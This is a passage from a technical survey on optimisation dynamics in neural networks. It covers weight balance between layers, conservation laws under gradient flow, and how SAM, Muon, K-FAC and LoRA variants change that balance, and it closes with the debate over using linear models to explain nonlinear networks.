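The imbalance shrinks fastest while the error is large. It keeps shrinking near the solution because the displacement itself creates an error of about $\rho\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, which gives a rate of about $2\rho^2$. With $\rho=0.1$, the network eventually balances as fast as it would under weight decay with $\mu=0.01$, but without the same penalty on the size of $W$.

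Li, Zhang and He (2024), in *Implicit Regularization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Scale-Invariant Problems*, derived bounds on this effect for general smooth losses and random batches. They measure imbalance by $B=\frac12(\|\mathbf x\|^2-\|\mathbf y\|^2)$, where $\mathbf x$ and $\mathbf y$ are the two groups of weights. When the loss depends on the inner product $\mathbf x\cdot\mathbf y$, small $\rho$ and sufficiently noisy data drive $B$ to zero. When it depends on the matrix $\mathbf x\mathbf y^\top$, which corresponds to one hidden unit with many inputs and outputs, the rate of change is

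$$\dot B=\rho\,\frac{\|\mathbf g_x\|^2-\|\mathbf g_y\|^2}{\sqrt{\|\mathbf g_x\|^2+\|\mathbf g_y\|^2}}+O(\rho^2),$$

with $\mathbf g_x$ and $\mathbf g_y$ the gradients for the two groups. The group with smaller weights usually has the larger gradient, so it catches up. In this case, $|B|$ shrinks only until it reaches a threshold that depends on the path of training. Noisier data produce larger gradients and therefore faster balancing.

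A practical example is LoRA, which adapts a large model by adding the product of two narrow trainable matrices to each of its frozen weight matrices. One of the two starts at zero, so the pair starts unbalanced. Li and colleagues used LoRA to adapt the language model RoBERTa-large to small data sets and found that SAM moved the pairs towards balance, while stochastic gradient descent did not. They then replaced SAM with a regulariser that imitates its effect on the imbalance but takes less computation. Average accuracy over six tasks was 80.0% with plain LoRA, 81.3% with SAM and 81.2% with the regulariser. This suggests that much of SAM's benefit on these tasks comes from its effect on balance, although the differences are small compared with the variation between runs on some tasks.

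If the layers start equal, SAM keeps them equal but changes which modes they learn first. Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, showed this for classification with diagonal linear networks, whose weight matrices are all diagonal. Suppose that there is one training example with features $x_1,x_2,\dots$ and that both layers of a two-layer network have the same positive weights $w_j$. After a change in the unit of time, the end-to-end coefficient of feature $j$ grows at the relative rate

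$$2x_j\Big(1-\frac{\rho x_j}{n}\Big),\qquad n=\sqrt{2\textstyle\sum_k x_k^2w_k^2}.$$

With features of 1 and 2 and $\rho=1$, the weaker feature grows faster than the stronger one while $n$ is below 3. If $n$ is below 2, the stronger feature shrinks, and if $n$ is below 1, both do, so a small enough initialisation collapses to zero. Under gradient flow, the stronger feature always grows faster. The reversal is temporary if the loss reaches zero and the direction of the learned map converges, because Moon and colleagues also proved that SAM then reaches the same direction as gradient descent.

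### Muon

Muon has become popular for training large models. It computes the singular value decomposition $USV^\top$ of each layer's gradient and steps along $-UV^\top$, so the step is equally large in every singular direction of the gradient. In *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026) studied a version without momentum in two-layer linear networks. They supported their conclusions with calculations and experiments rather than full proofs.

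Suppose that the layers are already aligned with each other and with the target. Each mode then has one positive strength per layer, $a$ and $b$, and a step changes both by the same amount:

$$a'=a+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(r),\qquad b'=b+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(r).$$

The difference $b-a$ therefore stays constant, whereas gradient flow conserves $b^2-a^2$. For matrices, the conserved quantity is

$$\sqrt{W_2^\top W_2}-\sqrt{W_1W_1^\top}.$$

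Unlike the law for gradient flow, this one holds only after alignment.

With Muon, an unbalanced start becomes more unbalanced by the usual measure, $b^2-a^2=(b-a)(a+b)$, because $b-a$ stays constant while $a+b$ grows. From $(a,b)=(0.005,\,2)$ with target 1, Muon with very small steps ends near $(0.41,\,2.41)$, and the imbalance rises from 4 to 5.64. Oscillation does not reduce the imbalance, because $a$ and $b$ also move together when they overshoot.

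Small random starts still lead to nearly balanced solutions. Differences between the layers build up while the layers align, and Rhee and colleagues found that this phase gets shorter as the initial weights shrink. But Muon is worse than gradient flow at keeping small imbalances small. If an aligned mode starts with layer strengths of 0.001 and 0.002 and has a target of 1, it ends with an imbalance of 0.002 under Muon but only 0.000003 under gradient flow.

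Muon also removes the long plateaus. In every layer, all modes grow by $\eta$ per step, whatever their current size or final strength. For the target $\mathrm{diag}(3,1)$ and a start near zero, the weak mode finishes growing after 1 unit of time and the strong one after 1.73. Muon therefore completes the modes in the opposite order to gradient descent, without passing through a sequence of low-rank solutions.

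Because Muon's steps do not scale with the error, it cannot diverge, but at a constant step size it keeps oscillating around the solution. Halving the step size at every step near the solution makes it converge geometrically. Muon can also get trapped near the origin if the layers start badly misaligned and the step is too large. For example, with a step size of 0.2, weights that start at $(-0.1,\,0.1)$ alternate forever between that point and $(0.1,\,-0.1)$.

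### Other optimisers from a balanced start

In *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace*, Sabanayagam and Lucey (2026) compared six optimisers in deep linear networks that start balanced and aligned with the target. These networks stay balanced if all layers use the same settings and the optimiser's updates preserve the alignment. Gradient descent, Muon and Shampoo (which rescales gradients using their accumulated history) preserve it. Adam and SignGD rescale each weight's update separately, so they preserve it only when the modes line up with the individual weights. Rotating the hidden units can therefore upset balance under Adam, although it makes no difference to gradient descent.

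K-FAC approximates the curvature of the loss and uses it to correct the slowdown that comes from multiplying layers. In the block model that Sabanayagam and Lucey analyse, a mode of strength $u$ follows

$$\dot u=N\,\frac{u^{2-2/N}}{u^{2-2/N}+\delta}\,(s-u),$$

where $\delta$ is a damping constant that practitioners add for numerical stability. If $\delta=0$, the mode learns at the constant relative rate of a single-layer network, multiplied by $N$. With $\delta=0.01$ and two layers, modes well below 0.01 grow slowly, as under gradient descent, and stronger ones hardly notice the damping. A setting that seems purely technical thus decides which modes the network learns late.

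An optimiser that learns weak modes early can still remove modes that the target lacks. In a balanced two-layer network, gradient flow takes 50 units of time to halve an unwanted mode of strength 0.01. Muon removes the mode in 0.1 units, because the strength in each layer falls from 0.1 to zero at a constant rate. The comparison covers only balanced starts, so it does not show whether these optimisers would remove an existing imbalance.

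### The same unbalanced start under each method

The table compares the imbalance after 100 units of time when the scalar equations above start from $(0.005,\,2)$ with target 1.

| Method | Imbalance, initially 4 |
|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 4.00 |
| Gradient descent, step size 0.1 | 3.94 |
| Gradient descent, step size 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Gradient flow with weight decay, $\mu=0.01$ | 0.54 |
| Stochastic gradient descent, step size 0.1, mean $g^2=0.1$ | about 1.4 |
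| SAM with very small steps, $\rho=0.1$ | about 0.5 |
| Muon with very small steps | 5.64 |

Weight decay, SAM and gradient noise would remove the rest of the imbalance in this example if training continued. In wider networks, noise would instead lead to an equilibrium determined by the data, and SAM may stop reducing the imbalance at a threshold. The imbalance that remains after training with large steps is permanent, because it stops changing once the error reaches zero.

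Weight decay is often much weaker than in the table. With $\mu=0.0001$ and a step size of 0.1, the imbalance takes about 35,000 steps to halve. A network that trains for a few thousand small steps on large batches therefore keeps nearly all its initial imbalance, and the results for gradient flow still approximate its behaviour well.

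## What carries over to nonlinear networks

In a linear network, rotating the hidden units and undoing the rotation in the next layer leaves the output unchanged. With ReLU between the layers, this generally fails, but the output still stays the same if all the weights into a hidden unit are multiplied by a positive number and the weights out of it are divided by the same number. This smaller set of symmetries gives a weaker conservation law, which conserves one number per hidden unit instead of a full matrix.

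### One conserved number per neuron

Take a hidden unit with incoming weights $\mathbf a$ and outgoing weights $\mathbf b$. For one training example, let $\mathbf h$ be the activity of the previous layer, $z=\mathbf a\cdot\mathbf h$ the unit's input and $\sigma(z)$ its output. Let $\mathbf g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the inputs of the next layer. The chain rule gives the gradients $\sigma(z)\,\mathbf g$ for $\mathbf b$ and $(\mathbf g\cdot\mathbf b)\,\sigma'(z)\,\mathbf h$ for $\mathbf a$. Under gradient flow, therefore,

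$$\frac{d}{dt}\|\mathbf b\|^2=-2\,\sigma(z)\,(\mathbf g\cdot\mathbf b),\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\|\mathbf a\|^2=-2\,\sigma'(z)\,z\,(\mathbf g\cdot\mathbf b).$$

ReLU has slope 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so $\sigma'(z)\,z=\sigma(z)$, and $\|\mathbf a\|^2$ and $\|\mathbf b\|^2$ change at the same rate. This holds for every example, and therefore for any data set, so the difference $\lambda=\|\mathbf b\|^2-\|\mathbf a\|^2$ never changes.

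*Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (Du, Hu and Lee, 2018) proved this for networks of any depth and any differentiable loss. The proof also covers leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of removing them. It does not cover tanh, because for tanh $\sigma'(z)\,z$ is smaller than $\sigma(z)$ when $z$ is positive.

The numbers $\lambda$ are the diagonal entries of the imbalance matrix $D_j$. The off-diagonal entries can now change when an example activates only one unit of a pair. Suppose a network has one input, two hidden units and one output, with incoming weights 1 and $-1$ and outgoing weights of 1. On an example with input 1 and target 2, only the first unit is active, and gradient flow initially increases both of its weights at rate 1. Each unit keeps $\lambda=0$, but the off-diagonal entry of the imbalance starts at 2 and initially grows at rate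 2.

Summing the law over all units shows that gradient flow also conserves the difference between the squared Frobenius norms of neighbouring layers. Du and colleagues proved that this version holds for any pattern of missing or shared weights, including convolutions. They also showed that the full matrix law holds for any two adjacent layers with no activation between them, even if the rest of the network is nonlinear.

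### What neuron-wise balance no longer guarantees

In a linear network, balance forces neighbouring layers to share singular values and directions. Neuron-wise balance does not. Consider

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each hidden unit has incoming and outgoing weight vectors of length 1, so every $\lambda$ is zero. The first layer's singular values are both 1, but the second layer's are $\sqrt2$ and 0.

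The end-to-end equation fails too, because a ReLU network has no single end-to-end matrix. It applies a different linear map for each pattern of active units. An equation for individual units survives in two-layer networks with one output, as Kunin and colleagues showed. Write $\mathbf w_k=b_k\mathbf a_k$ for the contribution of unit $k$. Then

$$\dot{\mathbf w}_k=-\big(b_k^2I+\mathbf a_k\mathbf a_k^\top\big)\sum_i c_{ki}\,\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)\,x_i ,$$

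where $f(x_i)$ is the network's output for example $i$, $y_i$ is the target, and $c_{ki}$ is 1 if the example activates the unit and 0 otherwise. The matrix in front is the preconditioner of a linear network with one hidden unit, and $\mathbf w_k$ and $\lambda_k$ still determine it. But the sum now differs from unit to unit, and it changes abruptly when a unit switches on or off for some example.

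Part of the sign trap carries over. If $\lambda_k=0$, then $b_k$ can reach zero only if $\mathbf a_k$ does too, which takes infinitely long. A balanced unit therefore never changes the sign of its outgoing weight. This rarely matters in a wide network, where other units have outgoing weights of the opposite sign.

### Counting the conservation laws

Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023), in *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow*, asked whether gradient flow conserves anything else. A conservation law must hold for every data set, so the gradient of the conserved function must be perpendicular to every direction in which some data set could push the weights. It must also be perpendicular to any new directions in which the weights can move by alternating between data sets. An operation called the Lie bracket gives these new directions. The number of independent laws is the number of weights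 minus the dimension of the space that all these directions span.

For a two-layer ReLU network without biases, the count is exactly one law per hidden unit at typical weights. For a two-layer linear network with $r$ hidden units it is

$$\tfrac12\,k\,(2r+1-k),$$

where $k$ is the smaller of $r$ and the total number of inputs and outputs. With 100 hidden units, 10 inputs and one output, the linear network has 1,045 independent laws and the ReLU network has 100. In both cases the known laws are the only ones. For deeper networks this is unproved, though numerical computations found no others.

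*Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) extended the analysis to residual networks and transformers. Transformers contain attention layers, which pass information between tokens. An attention layer has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices, $Q$ and $K$, determine how strongly tokens attend to each other, and the value and output matrices, $V$ and $O$, determine what information they pass on.

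| Part of the network | What gradient flow conserves | Are there other laws? |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional ReLU block | one number per hidden channel | no |
| Attention with one head | $QQ^\top-KK^\top$ and $VV^\top-OO^\top$ | no |
| Attention with several heads | the same two matrices for each head | unknown |
| Softmax classification layer | for each input, the sum of its weights to all classes | no |

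A skip connection, which adds a block's input to its output, does not affect the laws within the block, because it does not change how the output depends on the weights. But Marcotte and colleagues proved that, in convolutional residual networks, no law involves only the last layer of one block and the first layer of the next. Balance between neighbouring layers therefore does not extend across blocks, as it does across all the layers of a deep linear network, where the first layer constrains the last.

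Their analysis does not cover normalisation layers, which almost all large models use. A short calculation suggests that these layers change the conservation law. If a layer rescales a hidden unit's weighted input to a fixed size, the loss does not depend on the length of $\mathbf a$. The gradient is then perpendicular to $\mathbf a$, so gradient flow keeps $\|\mathbf a\|$ constant. Since $\|\mathbf b\|$ can still change, the unit need not keep its initial balance.

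With finite steps, the laws hold approximately. Marcotte and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 by stochastic gradient descent without momentum or weight decay, with ten runs at each learning rate from 0.001 to 0.005. The imbalance in the first block drifted in proportion to the square of the learning rate, as their bound predicts. A transformer trained on film reviews behaved the same way. However, the ResNet runs lasted only 50 steps. At a constant learning rate the bound grows with every step, so it guarantees little over a long run.

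The choice of optimiser matters more. Practitioners usually train transformers with Adam or a variant of it. Marcotte and colleagues studied a simplified Adam that uses only the signs of the gradients. In numerical computations, they found no conservation laws for two-layer linear networks or attention layers, except when every dimension is 1.

### Experiments on balanced and unbalanced starts

In early experiments by Arora, Golowich and colleagues, a small ReLU classifier for MNIST did better with balanced initialisation than with Gaussian initialisation. As in their linear experiments, the comparison did not separate the effect of balance from that of overall scale. Their procedure also balances the whole matrix $D_j$, but gradient flow in a ReLU network conserves only its diagonal.

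Kunin and colleagues later varied imbalance without changing the network's initial function. They divided the first layer's initial weights by a factor $\alpha$ and, in networks without normalisation layers, also multiplied the last layer's by $\alpha$. A value of $\alpha$ above 1 gives an upstream start, in which the early layers have small weights and learn faster.

In one test, a ReLU network with 50 hidden units learned from 1,000 examples generated by a three-unit network. Test error was lowest when the initialisation was upstream and its overall scale was small. Three further experiments were closer to practice.

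**Convolutional filters.** One experiment used a small residual network trained on CIFAR-10, with filters enlarged from 3 by 3 to 15 by 15 pixels to make the learned patterns easier to see. Networks whose filters started small ended with much smoother filters, closer to the edge detectors that image classifiers typically learn. Accuracy was similar for all initialisations, so the benefit was more interpretable filters. The direction of the effect is slightly uncertain because the paper's text and a figure caption disagree about which values of $\alpha$ correspond to small filters.

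**Hierarchical data.** The task came from the Random Hierarchy Model, which generates data from nested rules. Each of eight classes could be written as any of four pairs of symbols, and each symbol as any of four pairs of lower-level symbols, for three levels in total, giving 131,072 possible inputs. A network with three hidden layers of 64 units was trained on a fraction of these inputs and tested on 20,000 others. Across six values of $\alpha$ from 0.03 to 10, with six runs each, upstream initialisations reduced the number of training examples needed and downstream initialisations increased it.

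**Grokking.** In some tasks a network fits the training data early but generalises only much later, a delay called grokking. A one-layer transformer was trained on modular arithmetic for up to 30,000 steps, with five values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 10. Varying $\alpha$ changed only the embeddings, which make up less than 6% of the parameters. Shrinking them reduced the time to reach 99% validation accuracy considerably, and the fastest runs combined this imbalance with an output scale that favours rich learning.

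All the networks in these experiments were small. The results show that imbalance can help nonlinear networks, but not how much it would help a large model with tuned learning rates.

### Why the answer changes

Unbalanced starts can speed up feature learning in ReLU networks, though not in linear ones, because the imbalance affects how fast a hidden unit's incoming weights change direction. In the equations of Kunin and colleagues, this direction changes at a rate proportional to $b_k/\|\mathbf a_k\|$, and the size of the unit's contribution changes at a rate proportional to $b_k^2+\|\mathbf a_k\|^2$. For a unit with $b_k\|\mathbf a_k\|=0.01$, these factors are as follows.

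| $\lambda_k$ | Speed of turning | Speed of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (upstream) | 100 | 1.00 |
| 0 (balanced) | 1 | 0.02 |
| $-1$ (downstream) | 0.01 | 1.00 |

An upstream unit changes direction quickly because its incoming weight vector is so short that a small movement turns it completely. In a linear network, this barely affects the tangent kernel, so training is lazy. In a ReLU network, it also changes which examples activate the unit. The kernel depends on these activations, so it changes even though the weights have moved only a short distance. A downstream unit keeps its direction and changes only the size of its contribution, so the network fits the data with its initial random features, if it has enough units.

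Kunin and colleagues confirmed this on MNIST with LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. Its kernel changed early in training mainly because activation patterns changed, and adjusting $\alpha$ strengthened or weakened the effect.

Silent alignment also has a nonlinear counterpart. In a two-layer ReLU network trained on a task similar to exclusive-or, the activation regions rearranged while the output was still close to zero, and the network fitted the data afterwards. With an upstream start and small initial weights, the rearrangement phase was extremely short.

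### Low-rank adapters

Large models also contain products of matrices with no activation between them, where the full matrix law applies. LoRA, for example, replaces a frozen matrix $W_0$ with $W_0+BA$, where $A$ has $r$ rows and usually starts at random, and $B$ has $r$ columns and starts at zero.

If $G$ is the gradient with respect to the whole adapted matrix, the gradients of the factors are, up to a constant,

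$$\nabla_B=GA^\top,\qquad \nabla_A=B^\top G ,$$

as *Rethinking Adapter Placement* (2026) derives. At $B=0$ the second gradient vanishes, so the first step changes only $B$. The adapter can then respond only to inputs in the $r$ random directions that $A$ has selected. With 4,096 inputs and $r=16$, these directions contain on average 0.4% of the gradient's squared norm. The initial imbalance is $-AA^\top$, which makes this a downstream start.

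Castin, Nadjahi and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced LoRA*, studied how imbalance affects the end of training. The final speed depends on the condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the Hessian at the solution. If the required change $Z$ has rank $r$ and the loss is its squared distance from $BA$, the condition number is

$$\frac{\sigma_1(A)^2+\sigma_1(B)^2}{\min\big(\sigma_r(A)^2,\,\sigma_r(B)^2\big)} ,$$

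where $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th largest singular value. Castin and colleagues proved that balanced factors minimise it, with the value $2\sigma_1(Z)/\sigma_r(Z)$. If $Z$ has strengths 3 and 1, this is 6, and the best step size roughly halves the remaining loss at each step. With an imbalance of $20I$ the condition number is about 419, and each step removes only about 1%.

This reverses the earlier result for square layers, where the same imbalance made the learning speeds almost equal. In square layers, both factors help to correct every error. An adapter is much narrower than the matrix it changes, so some errors can be corrected by only one factor. If $A$ already selects the right input directions but $B$ sends them to slightly wrong outputs, some of these errors lie outside the range of $B$. Only changes to $B$ can correct them, and the speed of correction depends only on the size of $A$.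 For other errors, the speed depends only on the size of $B$. When one factor is small, one group of errors therefore shrinks slowly.

An adapter often has a lower rank than the ideal change. In that case, the smallest eigenvalue at a balanced solution is $\sigma_r(Z)-\sigma_{r+1}(Z)$, so training is slow if the strongest omitted mode is almost as strong as the weakest one included. If the modes have strengths 3, 1 and 0.9 and the adapter has rank 2, even the best condition number is 60.

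Their method, BaLoRA, replaces the factors with balanced ones after every optimiser step, without changing their product. In their experiments on several language models, it consistently outperformed LoRA and matched or outperformed several other variants, with little overhead. The theory only partly supports these results, because it describes gradient descent near a solution, whereas LoRA users normally train with AdamW. For a simplified version of Adam, their bounds determine the relevant condition number only to within a factor of the number of adapter parameters, in either direction.

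Other recent work changes the starting directions instead. *Between Gradient and Natural Gradient* (2026) notes that the standard start contains no information about the new task, and groups methods that take this information from the gradient. These methods rescale the gradient by an estimate of the loss curvature, and an exponent sets how strongly. With an exponent of 0 they use the gradient alone, and with an exponent of 1 they reproduce the method of *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026). *LoRA-GA$^2$* (2026) adds up gradients over several steps and builds the adapter from the strongest singular directions of the sum. It chooses these directions on the grounds that the leading singular directions of a gradient give the best small descent step among all changes of rank $r$. *LoRA-DA* (2025) also accounts for noise from limited training data, and reports higher final accuracy than existing starts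 on several benchmarks.

These methods resemble the decoupled starts of Saxe and colleagues. With squared loss and whitened inputs, the negative gradient at $W_0$ is exactly the change the adapter has to learn, so one backward pass is enough to find the singular vectors of that change. For a large nonlinear model, the gradient gives only a local estimate of these directions.

### Queries and keys

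Attention scores depend on $Q$ and $K$ only through the product $Q^\top K$. If a head starts with $QQ^\top=KK^\top$, the two-layer end-to-end equation describes how this product changes under gradient flow, although the loss as a function of $Q^\top K$ keeps changing as the other weights train. For a given gradient size, the product should then change faster in directions where it is already large, as in a balanced linear network.

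The usual random start is closer to balance here than in square layers. For independent Gaussian matrices with $r$ rows, $d$ columns and equal variance, the typical size of $QQ^\top-KK^\top$ relative to $QQ^\top$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(r+1)}{r+d+1}} .$$

This ratio is about 1 for square matrices, but 0.35 for an attention head of width 64 in a model of width 1,024, because the long rows average out much of the randomness. A LoRA adapter of similar shape starts with a ratio of 1 because one of its factors is zero. The conservation law does not establish whether exact balance would improve the training of attention layers, and Adam does not preserve the balance in any case.

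### The dispute over linear models

Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that theorists should study the layered structure of networks before their activation functions. They think training is driven mainly by feedback between layers, in which the size of each layer's weights sets how fast the other layers learn. They apply this idea to several phenomena in nonlinear networks.

Balance between layers may help explain neural collapse, in which the last hidden layer of a trained classifier represents each class by almost a single direction. An informal derivation treats the last layers as linear. Small initial weights make these layers nearly balanced, so they have the same rank after training. The output layer needs rank 10 for ten classes, so the features also have rank 10.

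Another is emergence, in which a model suddenly acquires a skill after a long plateau. Earlier work by Nam and others modelled this with

$$f(x)=\sum_k a_kb_k\,g_k(x),$$

where each $g_k$ computes one skill and each product $a_kb_k$ follows the sigmoid of a single mode. After calibration on the first skill only, the model closely predicted when a two-layer ReLU network would acquire the others.

Simon and colleagues defend linear networks on similar grounds. They point to behaviour that linear and nonlinear networks share, such as oscillations at the edge of stability. They also note that nonlinear networks often learn simple functions before complex ones, much as linear networks learn strong modes first.

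Linear networks cannot represent most useful functions, which is the most obvious objection to applying these results to nonlinear networks. For example, when the target is the product of two inputs that are each $1$ or $-1$, it has zero correlation with each input. The target matrix $\Phi$ is then zero, so a linear network of any depth has no mode to learn, although four ReLU units can compute the product exactly. With squared loss, a linear network's training also depends on the data only through the covariance of the inputs and their correlation with the targets. The nested rules of the Random Hierarchy Model can therefore influence training only through their effect on these two matrices.

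The emergence model avoids this limitation because its functions $g_k$, which are highly nonlinear parities, are built into the model. It can therefore predict when a network acquires a skill, but not how the network discovers the function behind it. The results on upstream starts are a more serious problem for the linear approach, because the linear theory wrongly predicts which starts learn features fastest. Nam and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to activation functions breaking the symmetry between layers. They accept that some phenomena may need nonlinear explanations, but argue that researchers have not yet found the limits of linear ones.

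Simon and colleagues call for solvable models that are nonlinear in both the data and the weights. Several exist, including models of attention and of two-layer networks with quadratic activations, but each describes only part of nonlinear training, and no common framework connects them.
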